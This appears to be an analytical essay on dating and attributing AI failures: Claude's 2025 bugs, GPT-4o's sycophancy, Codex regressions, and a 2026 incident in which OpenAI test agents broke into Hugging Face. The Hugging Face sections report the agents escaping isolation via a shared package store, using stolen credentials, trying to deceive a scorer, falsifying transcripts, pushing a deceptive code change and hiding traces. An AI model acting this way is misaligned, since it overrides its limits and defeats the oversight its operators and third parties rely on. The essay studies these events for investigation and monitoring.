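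The top-k fault dates back to at least December 2024. To choose the next token, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate, keeps the most likely ones and picks among them at random. Engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished from the list, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched precision. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely.

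In August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in "approximate top-k", a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. Under some conditions, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. This bug was probably older than the routing error but caused visible harm later, so which came first depends on whether one dates a fault from when it was introduced or from when it first caused visible harm.

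There is better evidence for the cause of this fault than for the causes of the other two. Engineers wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. However, the bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's failure to reproduce it in Sonnet 4 is therefore only weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was unaffected, and the company reversed the change there as a precaution.

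### How the published account changed

Anthropic reached its account of three faults in stages. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that the company had earlier reported bugs affecting Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which fits the dates later given for the corrupted output in those models. On 9 September, Anthropic listed two further issues in *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page. One was the routing error, and the other had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second issue.

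In the final account, McAllister listed Sonnet 4 among the models that produced corrupted output and treated the top-k fault there as only a possibility. An analyst who had relied on the earlier notice of 9 September would instead have attributed Sonnet's and Haiku's problems to a single bug.

The order of the corrupted output and the top-k fault is also unclear. McAllister dated the code behind the top-k fault to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another, and the status page has 26 August. The corrupted output began on 25 August, so it came first if the later date is right. Otherwise both began on the same day, and the dates don't show which came first. Time zones may explain the difference, since an evening release in California falls on the next day in UTC, which the status page uses.

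### Why complaints could not separate the faults

Each fault affected different platforms at different rates, which produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause", according to the postmortem as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Suppose a service has two types of server, A and B, and runs two versions of its software, 1 and 2. Each of the four combinations handles 1,000 requests a day, and users normally complain about 2 of those requests. One fault affects only type B servers and begins on Tuesday. Another affects only version 2 and begins on Wednesday. Both make answers worse in the same way, and each adds 10 complaints per 1,000 requests it affects.

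| Complaints about | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A, version 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Server A, version 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Server B, version 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Server B, version 2 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 8 | 28 | 48 |

If the version fault had begun on Tuesday and the server fault on Wednesday, the totals would still be 8, 28 and 48. An engineer who sees only the totals can't tell which fault came first, or even that there are two, because a single fault that got worse would produce the same totals. But if the company has recorded which server and version handled each request, the engineer can tell that the server fault came first, because on Tuesday both versions got worse on type B servers and neither did on type A.

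These records help only if the groups are mixed. If every type B server ran version 2 and every type A server ran version 1, both faults would raise complaints in the same group. The engineer would then need to replay the same requests with only the version changed.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to notice even when it is the only one. Suppose 0.8% of 100,000 requests go to faulty servers, the initial share in Anthropic's routing error. At the same complaint rates, the expected number of complaints rises from 200 to 208, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 14 in either direction. Among the 800 misrouted requests, though, the expected number rises from about 2 to about 10. At a share of 16%, the total reaches 360, far too large a rise to be explained by chance.

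At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints about Claude from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but by then the faulty releases of 25 and 26 August were also in service, so engineers had several recent changes to suspect and did not immediately connect the jump with a routine adjustment to load balancing. InfoQ quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the company had already had capacity and reliability problems during much of July and August.

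Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their own cloud services, where neither the corrupted output nor the top-k fault occurred. Only the routing error could have affected those customers, and it reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. That was too few for customer complaints to show the routing error's effect separately from the other two faults.

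### Tests that missed the faults, and limits on reading conversations

Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline that users reported. McAllister explained that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss the damage. The company also relied too much on evaluations whose results varied by chance. It has since developed more sensitive ones and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they might catch routing errors.

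Privacy rules slowed the investigation further by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations with Claude, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often lacked the examples they needed to identify or reproduce a bug.

This explains some of the delay but probably not most of it. An engineer doesn't have to read a conversation to see that a short request went to a server meant for long ones. Anthropic could eventually count such requests, judging by the percentages it published. McAllister wrote that the company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and this gap seems more important.

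OpenAI tried to make that connection a month later, when users complained that Codex, its programming agent, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that had handled it. The team also tested each type of hardware and successive versions of the software. It found several small causes rather than a single large one. Some older machines, for example, gave slightly worse results, and the team removed them.

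The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom resembles Claude's stray Thai and Chinese characters, but it had a different cause, a fault in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce. An investigator who had just read Anthropic's postmortem might easily have suspected the chips.

### An exact date without a cause

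OpenAI had faced a different problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, very sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a precise timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

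Given the timing, the update almost certainly caused the change in behaviour, but it combined several changes to training. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others concerned memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially judged that each had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" when combined. It suspected that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

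All these changes reached users in the same release, so even accurate release times could not separate them. Going back to the old version tested all the changes together. Even the three changes that OpenAI named have eight possible combinations, counting none of them, and OpenAI did not report a full test, which would require training a model for each combination.

OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy in GPT-4o also grew more complicated within days. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, of 29 April, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. By 2 May the company listed that focus as one of several possible contributors. The later version describes more fairly what the company knew, though it is less satisfying to read.

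Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. It had no release test for sycophancy, and the trial was a poor way to detect it because it measured what users liked.

### Better and worse accounts in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a postmortem of another decline, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

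- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which harmed the quality of code. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

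By these dates, only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days, and none of the three should have affected an up-to-date user between 10 and 16 April. If quality stayed low throughout that gap, which someone could check, the list of changes is incomplete.

The reconstruction is better in some ways than the one from 2025. Anthropic named the models affected by each change and the software versions that contained the last two fixes. It also tested the effect of the instructions by removing lines from them, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3% for two models. That is a counterfactual test, although a small drop on one evaluation out of many may partly reflect chance. But unlike the 2025 postmortem, the account doesn't give the share of requests that any of the changes affected.

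The session bug took more than a week to track down, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers who failed to reproduce the bug could have wrongly concluded that users were imagining it.

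Another Anthropic postmortem, *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), does not provide a usable order of failures. It attributes about two hours of errors, in two incidents on 12 and 13 January, to mismatched settings that overloaded some servers. It does not give the date the mismatch arose or explain why there were two incidents.

OpenAI's most thorough account of this kind, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), concerns its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins. Investigators found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. They then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher.

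This is much stronger evidence about a cause than OpenAI had offered for GPT-4o, but it is less certain when the habit began. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, and conceded that it may have started earlier. It also believes the habit spread to other personalities when later training reused the model's own outputs. The fact that mentions rose at nearly the same rate with and without the Nerdy instructions supports this. But OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so even if the goblins disappear, it will be unclear whether the reward or the data had sustained them.

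### What outsiders can check

No independent investigator examined any of these incidents the way the NTSB examined the crash in Tempe. Outsiders can't inspect the request logs, routing records or most of the code, so they have to take the dates and percentages on trust. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints in the spring, and those users couldn't use the company's records to prove their case.

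Users have some evidence of their own. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) mentions Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,000 tool calls. Users can date a change in an agent's behaviour more reliably from such files than from memory, but they can't tell from them which server produced an answer.

They also can't show whether a change was a fault or a decision. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's plan to limit the later model Claude Fable 5 on some requests related to developing advanced AI, without visibly switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. A user whose request triggered the safeguard could mistake the result for a bug.

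Outsiders can do much more when the code is public. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch traced slow performance in Codex to a security change that OpenAI merged on 30 September 2025 and released the next day. The change silently deleted settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries. In one test, a calculation took 0.24 seconds with the settings intact and 2.71 seconds without them.

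The fault was already in service when OpenAI published its own investigation on 31 October, and that report doesn't mention it. OpenAI's tests had covered the affected versions, but the slowdown appeared only on computers set up in particular ways. In January 2026 the developer reported the cause with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. Public code was enough to date this fault to a single release, but working out how many of the autumn's complaints it caused would take OpenAI's usage records and details of users' own computers.

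## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident was far more serious than the problems people had complained about with Claude and Codex, and OpenAI gave outside investigators access to internal records that those people did not have. Three detailed accounts of the attack now exist. Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, and OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, did its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

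### From isolated tests to an attack

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. As proof, the agent retrieves a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

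The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they shared a store of software packages and discovered they could leave each other messages there. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, got into the company's production systems, and copied private data and code.

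Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It announced the break-in three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July.

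On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its investigation. The matching credentials linked the two companies' records without a comparison of clocks.

### The three accounts side by side

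All times in this table are in UTC. The Hugging Face column draws on two summaries of the company's timeline, Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start the main message board | | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |
| Agents first run commands on an outside company's computer | 9 July, 04:01 | 9 July, 08:30 | Morning of 9 July |
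| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials | 10 July (reconnaissance) | 10 July, 09:41 | 10 July, about 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server first gives up internal data | | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 |
| Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face server | | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 |
| Many agents stop at the same moment | | | 12 July, about 01:30 |
| Agents reach Hugging Face's source code | 12 July | Listed 12 July, 22:59; copied 13 July, 00:50 | |

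OpenAI and METR give times within a few minutes of each other for the three most important events, from the discovery of the credentials to the first command on a Hugging Face server. Their accounts of the discovery differ on the number of credentials. OpenAI counted 14 that worked, while METR wrote that the agent quickly found two.

The seven-hour gap in the first row probably arises because OpenAI dated the board from a test entry, while METR dated it from the first message meant for other agents. METR reports that the agent behind the main board made some test entries and posted its first real message seven hours after discovering it could post. Seven hours before METR's time of 23:00 is 16:00, almost exactly OpenAI's time.

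Which board came first depends on what one counts, as with the labels in Tempe. METR found that some agents were already exchanging messages elsewhere in the package store by 17:00, hours before the first message on the main board, but the main board is older if test entries count. METR also quotes two messages from the other board, but says in a footnote that it doesn't know when agents posted them, so they aren't evidence that the other board was earlier.

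OpenAI says agents had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May, during training. It also says it wiped a board older than these two when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July.

The conflict over the outside computer is harder to explain. Intelliway puts the first confirmed commands at 04:01 and reports that the agent already had full control of the machine by then. OpenAI dates the first commands to 08:30 and full control to 11:34. If both mean the same machine, as seems likely, the earlier time is more plausible, because OpenAI's own table shows that an agent posted complete instructions for getting in at 03:32. A "first" in a timeline is only the earliest case investigators found, and other records may contain an earlier one.

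The accounts also give different impressions of how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's first disclosure describes "an autonomous AI agent system", and a Hugging Face engineer quoted by Fortune (2026) speaks of "the agent". METR found hundreds of agents with their own transcripts, and several of these agents gave out assignments. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 actions, but a list of commands reaching its servers couldn't show that one agent had acted at another's request. Showing that required the agents' messages and transcripts, which only OpenAI had.

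The end of the attack also looks different from source to source. METR describes the attack as winding down after many agents, including all eleven it identified as the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. But noze's daily figures show 3,892 actions on 12 July, about half the 7,677 of the day before but slightly more than the 3,779 of 9 July. OpenAI's table places the entry into Hugging Face's internal network late on 12 July and the copying of its source code after midnight. The message board was much quieter by then, but the remaining agents were still gaining access to more sensitive systems.

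### Agreement that is partly borrowed

The close match between OpenAI's times and METR's would be stronger evidence if the two had worked independently. METR wrote that it relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details of the attack, and OpenAI wrote that METR's assessment had informed its own analysis. OpenAI also supplied all the transcripts METR studied and chose the dates the investigation covered.

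METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither copied the other's final text. But a mistake in OpenAI's data could appear in both accounts. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July is more independent, because the company wrote it before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. It confirms that AI agents broke in that week but gives far less detail about the order of events.

### Why the agents attacked

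The three accounts agree more on what the agents did than on why. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers, saying the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

In METR's account, agents found a way within hours of the board's creation to obtain flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to deceive this scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held clues about it. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

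METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack between 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. An AI analyst read their transcripts and recorded every motive that each agent had expressed:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

When the analyst had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and it noted that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's transcript because it contained a solution, or because it showed how the scorer had treated a solution.

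METR's explanation is better supported because it accounts for agents that kept going after they had their flags. OpenAI's may fit the beginning better. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have started on the morning of 9 July, when the agent that had created the board was seeking a restricted dataset of runs on a similar test. The reason agents joined two days later can't explain why that search began.

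The difference matters for causal order because METR's version contains an extra step, the agents' false belief about the scorer. The counterfactual test would require rerunning the agents under the same conditions, except that they know there is no such check, to see whether they still attack. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, and METR could not run it. OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't either.

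There is better evidence that the impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The board can't have made the tasks unsolvable, so the tasks probably led agents to the board. But OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join, and an agent with an unsolvable task is likely to use more of its budget. The two figures therefore can't separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of the extra time an agent spent on it.

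### Putting times on the transcripts

METR's transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. So METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by asking its computer for the date or receiving a freshly dated reply from a website. A program extracted these times and discarded any that contradicted the order of the transcript or its start and end times.

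METR then estimated the times in between by counting messages, meaning steps in the transcript. If an agent saw a clock at 10:00 and again at 10:30, with 60 steps in between, METR's method treats each step as taking 30 seconds and places the twentieth at 10:10. But if the first step was a 20-minute wait and the other 59 split the remaining ten minutes evenly, the twentieth ended at about 10:23, and the estimate is about 13 minutes too early.

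METR had less evidence for timing events before the first clock sighting and after the last. It extended the pattern only if at least four nearby sightings fitted a straight line well. Otherwise, it relied on the transcript's approximate start or end time. For the early part of some transcripts, it also used the recorded creation time of the agent's first message on the board.

To test the method, METR hid one known time at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes. Among the roughly 280 larger errors, the worst was about nine hours and the fifth-worst was about 20 minutes.

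But the test mostly covers the stretches that were easiest to time. If an agent checks the clock every minute for an hour and then works for five hours without checking it, the first hour supplies nearly 60 test cases, each with a known time about a minute away on either side. The next five hours supply none because they contain no known times to hide, even though bad estimates are most likely there. METR acknowledged this and warned that estimates in such stretches, or near the start or end of a transcript, could be wrong by hours.

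OpenAI checked more directly by retrieving the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were clock sightings, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between sightings, and METR's estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but ten estimates is a small sample. If a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, ten chosen at random would still include no bad ones about 6% of the time.

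### Which claims about order survive

The clock rule requires a gap of more than 2e. The median error of 12 seconds is too small to use as e, because half of the tested errors were larger. Five minutes is a sensible value where clock sightings were frequent, but elsewhere e may be several hours. The table below applies the rule to some of METR's claims.

| Claim | Gap | Times settle it if e is below |
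|---|---|---|
| An agent found credentials before a Hugging Face server gave up data | 19 hours | 9.5 hours |
| The server gave up data before agents ran commands on one | 11 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| Agents used the other board before the first message on the main one | About 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| One agent set up a personal inbox before another copied the idea | About 7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
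| Seven agents stopped before another warned of a dangerous experiment | Up to 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes at most |

The first claim would hold even with the nine-hour error, because the same agent found the credentials and later obtained the data, and the order of steps within one transcript is known. METR's times alone could not support the second claim if they were off by that much, but OpenAI's table gives nearly the same times, and agents had posted on the board about the first success long before the second.

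The second agent's transcript establishes the order in the inbox claim, even though a seven-minute gap is too short to trust if e is five minutes. The transcript shows the second agent looking at the first agent's inbox and deciding to use the same convention, so the inbox must already have existed. This is an example of Lamport's happens-before relation, with the inbox as the message.

An even earlier inbox apparently had no such influence. METR found that an agent had created it at 21:13 on 9 July, and that no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent created its own inbox. METR judged that this agent had invented the idea independently, because its written reasoning described the inbox as a departure from existing practice that it might introduce. Someone with only the times would probably conclude that it had copied the first agent.

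The evidence that the experiment crashed seven agents is much weaker. On the evening of 9 July, an agent told others to stop an experiment because the volunteers had suddenly gone silent. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before this warning, while no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. This is consistent with the experiment having crashed them, but METR did not confirm that these seven were the volunteers. The transcripts' end times were also approximate, so an error of a few minutes could move some of the agents out of the five-minute period.

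METR doubted some of its own results. At least three agents seemed to have made a technical discovery before the agent that made it widely known, and METR listed inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation. Its search also found an apparent use of the discovery from before the main board existed. METR thought this was a mistake caused by a misplaced part of a transcript, a wrong timestamp or a false match. That is probably right, but as with the corrected clocks of 2003, the revised order can't then be used as evidence that the discovery depended on the board.

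METR's hourly charts clearly show that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, and errors of a few minutes hardly affect them. The text is less clear about when most agents joined. METR calls 08:00 to 09:00 the peak hour for joining, but also describes hundreds of agents switching to the attack at around noon. Ordinary timing errors can't explain a difference this large. METR may have counted an agent as joining when it made its first small contribution and as switching when it dropped its other work.

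### An agent that misjudged its own part

When other agents began to post on the main board, the agent that had created it wrongly concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time. METR traced the messages and found that these agents had come across the board after the first message and then worked out how to reply. Within three hours, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages.

Like an engineer's chat message, the agent's reasoning shows what it believed at the time. It is poor evidence of the agent's influence on the others, because the agent could not see what they had read before they posted. An investigator with only this transcript might have accepted the agent's account.

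The agent was partly right, though. Other agents were already using a different board that it did not know about, and OpenAI found that its models had learned during training to improvise such channels. If the agent had never posted, another might well have started a similar board. METR showed that this board grew from the agent's message, but that does not show that the attack depended on the message.

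### How the story changed as the records grew

METR had originally planned a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each time they revised their account substantially.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the main board |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

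Most entries were fragments of files, which is why 1.2 million of them amount to only about 70,000 messages and files.

On the second visit, METR tested how complete the transcripts were. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the writers of only three, while OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25%, which was probably slightly too low because the search had missed some. METR estimated that its second report was based on roughly 30% of the relevant activity and warned that important events could be missing.

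OpenAI's selection of the 285 transcripts may have distorted the reconstructed order of events as well as left gaps. Its staff had searched for signs of the steps in the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way help trace the attack, but they tend to omit what agents were doing before Hugging Face became a target, which can make the attack look like the purpose from the start. For the third visit, OpenAI selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board, regardless of what the agent had been doing there.

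METR needed this larger set to put the agents' big joint projects in order and to show that the attack had grown out of their attempts to deceive the scorer. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was part of an agent's name and not a stage in a project, as it had previously thought. Only then did METR discover that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts.

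METR then repeated the completeness test. This time it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and probably the right agent for six more. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could reasonably be between about 86% and 97%.

Two of the missing actions came from the same agent. A technical reset had returned it to an earlier state and erased part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. The agent later found them and reasoned that it could not remember sending them. The missing events could not have been recovered from its transcript or its reasoning.

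Other gaps are harder to measure. Agents also communicated through channels outside the main board. METR thought these carried only a small share of the messages, but a missing message can hide the link between two events, like the telephone call in Lamport's example. Agents may also have altered messages on the board itself, since they had gained administrator rights over the package store a week before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

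The account has grown since August. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reconstructs events from evidence the agents left in public. It reports that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, tried to remove traces of their work and searched the company's Slack for information about their test. The Slack search fits METR's view of the motive, though information about a test could also include its answers. Others can check the investigators' claims without OpenAI's permission because the evidence is public and the investigators have released a dataset.

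### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of this output.

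Some of the mistakes were simple. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

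METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. It thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But no human team could have covered the material in the time available.

These weaknesses affect the account of motives more than the order of events. METR could compare its times with exact ones from OpenAI and trace messages back to the actions that produced them, so it had a fair chance of catching an analyst's mistake about order. It had no comparable check on motives, where an analyst that sympathised with the agents would distort the account most.

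Hugging Face also used AI for much of its analysis, but with a different model, the open-source GLM 5.2. The two investigations are therefore less likely to have made the same mistakes than if both had used GPT-5.6 Sol, so where they agree about events on Hugging Face's servers, their agreement is stronger evidence.

### Would an earlier alarm have helped?

OpenAI has since expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It claims the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

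OpenAI's first recorded entry on the main board came about 60 hours before a Hugging Face server exposed internal data, and almost 42 hours before an agent found the credentials. An alarm at any time on 8 July would be consistent with the claim, whichever event counts as the breach.

It is less certain that the monitor would have raised an alarm, because OpenAI does not describe how it tested this. The company already knew what the attack looked like by then, and it acknowledges that hindsight has made it better at finding such behaviour. A fair test would run the monitor on records from before the attack, with settings chosen by people who did not know about the attack, and would also count false alarms.

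The claim also covers only the alert, which prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to that test and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had a second warning when the store broke down on 4 July. It investigated again, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

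OpenAI's new rules address this by requiring staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. An alarm on 8 July would probably have prevented the attack if this rule had been in force, but events in June suggest that without the rule the test might well have continued despite the alarm.

### The terms of access

OpenAI had a good deal of control over how METR investigated it. It set the period and agreed the seven questions with METR. It supplied the data and could remove any information that was not already public. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The two exchanged drafts for more than three weeks.

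An investigator who depends on a company's goodwill may soften its findings, and METR partly accepted this criticism. It wrote that its need for good working relationships with AI companies, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting outsiders in, had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It nevertheless stood by its claims and conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions other than what the report points out.

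That answer is credible for the events METR examined. METR's report contradicts OpenAI's on the motive and describes its own weaknesses in unusual detail. OpenAI also provided much more data after METR complained of gaps, which a company trying to hide the sequence would be unlikely to do.

The limited scope of METR's investigation is a more serious problem for establishing causal order. METR could not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July. OpenAI traces the habit of leaving messages to training in May and believes that training reinforced it. If so, an important cause lies outside the period METR examined, and the only evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

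## Tests of whether an agent's first error can be found

A transcript usually shows the order of an agent's steps, but not which step caused the run to fail. For the Hugging Face attack, METR had a nearly complete record of the main message board but could not rerun the agents, so it had to judge which events had mattered. Researchers have tested how well people and language models make such judgements about much smaller failures. They have also begun to restart agents partway through an incident to see what changes the outcome.

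### Defining the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error for teams of agents that take turns to act. A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with the earlier steps unchanged, the mistake replaced by a correct action, and the later steps adjusted accordingly. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

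This is the counterfactual test applied to a single step, and its result depends on what happens to the later steps. Suppose a team of agents has to work out the number of days between two events. One agent copies a date wrongly at step 3, and another makes a separate mistake in the subtraction at step 8. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the other in place, so the answer is still wrong. The run therefore has no decisive error, although either mistake was enough to spoil the answer.

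Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the later steps become correct too. Under that assumption step 3 is decisive, but correcting a date also fixes an unrelated arithmetic mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue as it would after the correction. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) looks for the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, which would again be step 3. Two analysts could therefore label the same run differently even if they agree on everything that happened in it.

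Under any of these definitions, the decisive error can come well before the first visible sign of trouble. If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 6 and a program crashes at step 20 because the file is missing, the crash is a symptom of the deletion. The decisive error can also come after the first mistake, because agents sometimes recover from their mistakes.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams, and their runs lasted at most ten steps. People designed the other team, Magentic-One, which had five agents and whose runs lasted from 5 to 130 steps.

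Three experts on AI agents divided the failures among themselves. For each failure, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, gave a reason, and noted any doubt. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and then each checked a colleague's labels. The work took 84 hours, nearly half an hour per failure.

This procedure gave every failure a single label but did not properly measure how much people agree. The experts disagreed about some of the doubtful cases before discussing them. When an expert felt sure, the others saw that label before checking it, and people probably accept an existing label more often than they would have chosen it themselves. The experts also judged from the logs what a correction would have done, but did not make it and rerun the agents. A high score on Who&When therefore shows that a method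 agrees with these experts, but its answers may still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model find the error:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
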